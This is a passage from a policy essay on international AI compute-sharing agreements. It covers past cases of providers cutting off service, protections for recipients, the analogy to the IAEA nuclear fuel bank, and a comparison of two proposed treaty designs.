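- In October 2019, Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts to comply with an American executive order. The order targeted the Maduro government, but Adobe read it broadly enough to cut off every designer and newspaper in the country. It dropped the plan three weeks later, after getting a licence from Washington.
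- In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplies commercial satellite images, during a dispute between the two presidents over how to end the war with Russia. Access returned within days.
- In July 2025, Microsoft blocked the email accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India doesn't apply those sanctions. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, when Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

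A fourth case is disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, but Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a situation even closer to shared compute, in which businesses lost their access to frontier models through the major clouds in 2026.

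These cases are few compared with the millions of foreign customers who have never lost service, and most of the interruptions were short. But a three-week interruption would be a disaster for a country that runs its hospitals on one provider's machines. A small annual risk also adds up over a long agreement. If the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

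A better contract with the company wouldn't have helped much in most of these cases, because a company has to obey its government's sanctions whatever it has promised its customers. So the recipient needs a promise from the provider's government too. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to make such a promise more believable. A government can first build a record of keeping smaller promises, or let an international institution check that it delivers what it promised. If China agreed to pause some of its frontier work, for instance, it might keep the programme intact so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.

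A smaller recipient could do something similar by keeping a few engineers and a modest cluster of its own. That would make it easier to move to another shared service, though it wouldn't replace one.

### What could protect the recipient?

**Several suppliers.** If a recipient has two suppliers and each has an unrelated 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.25%, or about 2.5% over ten years. But two American cloud companies have to obey the same sanctions, so having both is hardly safer than having one. A European or Gulf supplier would be more independent, although it probably uses American chips and needs licences to buy more. To keep its full service after losing one of three equal suppliers, a recipient also has to pay for 50% more compute than it needs.

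**Compute in a third country.** Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection like an embassy's. A recipient could seek the same status for machines in a country that both sides trust. This would stop the provider's government from seizing the machines, but it wouldn't stop an American company from locking the accounts, and US export rules would still apply to the chips. Scher and colleagues mention third-country hosting for the opposite purpose, so that others can confiscate or destroy a state's AI infrastructure if that state leaves their treaty. The agreement with the host would have to specify which purpose the site serves.

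Shared control of the off switch can either raise or lower the risk of a wrongful shutdown. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, or that new chips could need approval from several parties to keep running. Both ideas make a wrongful shutdown more likely because they give more parties the power to stop the machines. To protect a recipient, the rule has to require several parties to agree before the machines can be stopped. For example, the provider, the recipient and a neutral body could each hold a key, with two of the three needed for a suspension.

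Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes another kind of multiparty control, in which chips can't begin a frontier training run until every party has approved it. A party that refuses can block new training but can't interrupt a service already running. This control suits inference-only access well, if chipmakers can build it.

A two-of-three rule is slow unless the neutral body has someone on duty day and night. The agreement could let the provider pause suspect machines on its own for up to 24 hours and require the neutral body's consent for anything longer. The example cluster would complete about a third of a 10^24 FLOP training run in 24 hours. The provider might abuse these short pauses, so it should have to pay for each one that turns out to be unfounded.

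Paying in advance helps a recipient only if the price is fixed and a third party holds the money. Otherwise the provider could keep the payment and still cut off access. A deposit from the provider would be more useful. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, so a deposit of that size would let the recipient buy its own chips after a wrongful cut-off, though it might not find a seller during a shortage.

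The parties could put a closed model's weights in escrow instead of money. A software company sometimes leaves its source code with an agent, who gives it to customers if the company goes out of business, and an agent could hold model weights on the same terms. Providers would probably refuse to do this for their best models, because they couldn't undo a release of the weights. The recipient could instead test an open model in advance and keep it ready to run elsewhere, which is a weaker substitute but doesn't require anyone's permission.

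The agreement can list the grounds for suspension, such as training on the shared machines, loading a model that isn't on the permitted list, or turning inspectors away. A provider's government will almost certainly want a national security exception, and a broad one would make the list of grounds useless. A long notice period would limit the harm from such an exception. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state must give 12 months' notice.

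A recipient could use a year's notice to find another supplier. The provider wouldn't want an angry recipient to have unrestricted use of 10,000 chips during that year, but it could prevent this by providing the service through its own software.

### Reactor fuel without enrichment

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for letting countries use a technology without its most dangerous part. Running a model corresponds to burning reactor fuel, and training one corresponds to enriching uranium. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5% of the isotope that splits easily, while a bomb needs around 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. A country that buys its fuel doesn't need centrifuges, so its neighbours have less reason to fear that it will build a bomb.

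American agreements to supply nuclear fuel usually forbid a country to enrich American-supplied uranium without American consent, but leave it free to enrich its own. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes nearly 50 recipient countries as agreeing not to enrich uranium, which is stricter than what most of the agreements require. The United Arab Emirates did promise in 2009 not to enrich at all. An inference-only condition on shared chips resembles the usual agreement, since the recipient may still train on other machines.

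The Emirati agreement also lets the UAE ask for the same terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East a more generous nuclear deal. Recipients of compute might copy this feature.

Buyers of nuclear fuel fear being cut off, as compute recipients do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, keeps a reserve for them in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The fuel bank has operated since 2019 and can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. Donors including the United States, the European Union, the UAE, Kuwait and a charity backed by Warren Buffett gave $150 million for it. The IAEA owns the uranium, although Kazakhstan hosts it.

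A country can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

- It has lost its supply of reactor fuel and can't get more on the market or from another government.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material, and its board isn't considering any problem with inspections there.
- The country has an agreement in force that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection.

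The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the IAEA can restock. The buyer doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

These conditions would suit shared compute quite well. A country that lost its service over a trade dispute would qualify, while one that had blocked an inspection wouldn't. The original provider would have no vote. The second condition would need some care. A provider could make an accusation just before cutting off the service, to stop the recipient from using the reserve, so an accusation alone shouldn't disqualify the recipient.

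### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear comparison fails on the main problem for an inference-only agreement, which is checking that the recipient isn't training models. A reactor can't enrich uranium, so an inspector who sees a reactor and no centrifuges has learned a lot. But chips that run models can usually train them too, so an inspector who sees 10,000 GPUs learns very little about what they are used for.

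The comparison with nuclear fuel supply is closer for by-products. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a country with a reprocessing plant can separate and use in a bomb, so some suppliers take the fuel back. A model's outputs can likewise be used to train another model. Keeping those outputs on the provider's premises is similar to taking back the fuel, although text, unlike plutonium, is easy to copy.

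Losing a supplier also takes effect faster for rented compute than for nuclear fuel. A reactor typically replaces about a third of its fuel every one to two years, so a country that loses its supplier has months to find another. Rented compute stops within minutes, so a reserve would have to be ready to take over almost immediately.

The reserve would also lose its value quickly. Uranium in a steel cylinder keeps for decades, but a fixed stock of chips soon becomes a much smaller share of the world's compute. Idle chips are also expensive to own in a shortage. Countries would do better to insure each other with machines that are already in use. If 11 countries each had a 10,000-chip cluster and one lost its cluster, the other ten could replace it by giving up 1,000 chips each.

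Some critics reject the nuclear model altogether. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call the nuclear rules essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no such input because smugglers have taken advanced chips to China in large numbers, today's chipmakers' lead is temporary, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Open models that are nearly as good as the best would also give states less reason to want the controlled chips. Klyman and Piliero add that no technical line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, and that very little can stop a model from spreading once it is released.

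This is a strong case against trying to control all the world's AI by controlling chips, but a weaker one against a single sharing agreement. A provider that rents out machines can cut off one recipient no matter how many chips others have smuggled, and losing access hurts the recipient as long as compute is scarce. But the penalty gets weaker as alternatives improve. If a recipient can rent similar machines from a Chinese company next year, the threat of suspension won't deter it much.

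Horowitz and Kahn write that even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A recipient that trains illegally for three days therefore gains much less than one that trains for three months, so the provider can usually escalate its response gradually. The exception would be an AI system so powerful that whoever had it first gained a lasting advantage, an idea Horowitz and Kahn consider unproven.

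*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. For example, the fuel bank's conditions for releasing fuel carry over to compute much better than its stockpile does.

### Two designs for a treaty

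A treaty could set common rules for many providers and recipients, unlike the two-party agreements discussed so far. The two proposals mentioned above would do this very differently. Scher and colleagues want to stop the world from building superintelligent AI until it is safe, perhaps for decades. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants frontier development to continue under supervision. His Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that don't meet the standards of a new International AI Agency.

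| | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Belfield, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval from 10^22; free below that | Allowed, with risk assessments and tests for frontier models (around 10^26 FLOP and above) |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP; needs approval from 10^22 | No separate limit |
| Running existing models | Allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed |
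| Who inspects | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services | National regulators at first; later the agency, mostly by remote checks |
| Who decides | An American and Chinese council, by consensus | The participating states, relying on the agency's standards; no voting rule |
| Penalty | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | No more imports of advanced chips until the country complies |

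Although Scher and colleagues have the stricter aim, their draft would restrict the health ministry less than a complete ban on training would. The ministry's fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so it would need no approval. The ministry could use about 170 times as much text before it reached 10^22 FLOP.

The draft treaty allows existing models to keep running partly because, in August 2025, they didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Scher and colleagues warn that if that changed, the treaty would have to control inference too, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic's figures from a year later, on the share of its research done by Claude, make the assumption seem less likely to hold.

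The limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes from a delay calculation like the one above. With 8-bit numbers and at 50% of peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the banned level. An owner could therefore reach the first level unnoticed, but reaching the second would take a long time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding all clusters larger than 16 chips would be difficult.

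A more serious weakness is that the council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence, and the draft lets states act on credible evidence without asking the council first. But their remaining options would be sanctions, sabotage and military strikes, which are dangerous between nuclear powers.

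Belfield's penalty is much milder and much slower. A country that can't import new chips keeps the ones it has, and falls behind over a year or more as others buy better ones. That could be fast enough for the 10,000-chip cluster, which needs more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 500,000 H100s would reach that total in six days. A violator would therefore have to be caught before it had bought that many chips, which is why Belfield wants a registry that tracks them from the factory. He also assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and says his plan would be much less compelling if distributed training improved.

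Belfield expects that China would probably stay outside, at least at first, because his agreement builds on export controls directed against it. There is some historical reason for concern. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the present controls cut China off, whereas his agreement would offer it a way back.

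Scher and colleagues avoid that problem by giving China a veto, but the other countries get no vote unless the council admits them. A small country that left the treaty would have to give up its larger clusters or let inspectors disable them.

Neither design does much about a provider that breaks the terms. Under Belfield's agreement, a country that meets the standards may import chips, but nobody has to sell it any. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales between members would normally be approved, and any member can complain about another, but a complaint against the United States would go to a council that can't act without American consent. Either treaty could include a rule like the fuel bank's and guarantee replacement compute to a compliant country that loses its supply. However, someone would have to provide that compute, and nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute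 is in the United States.
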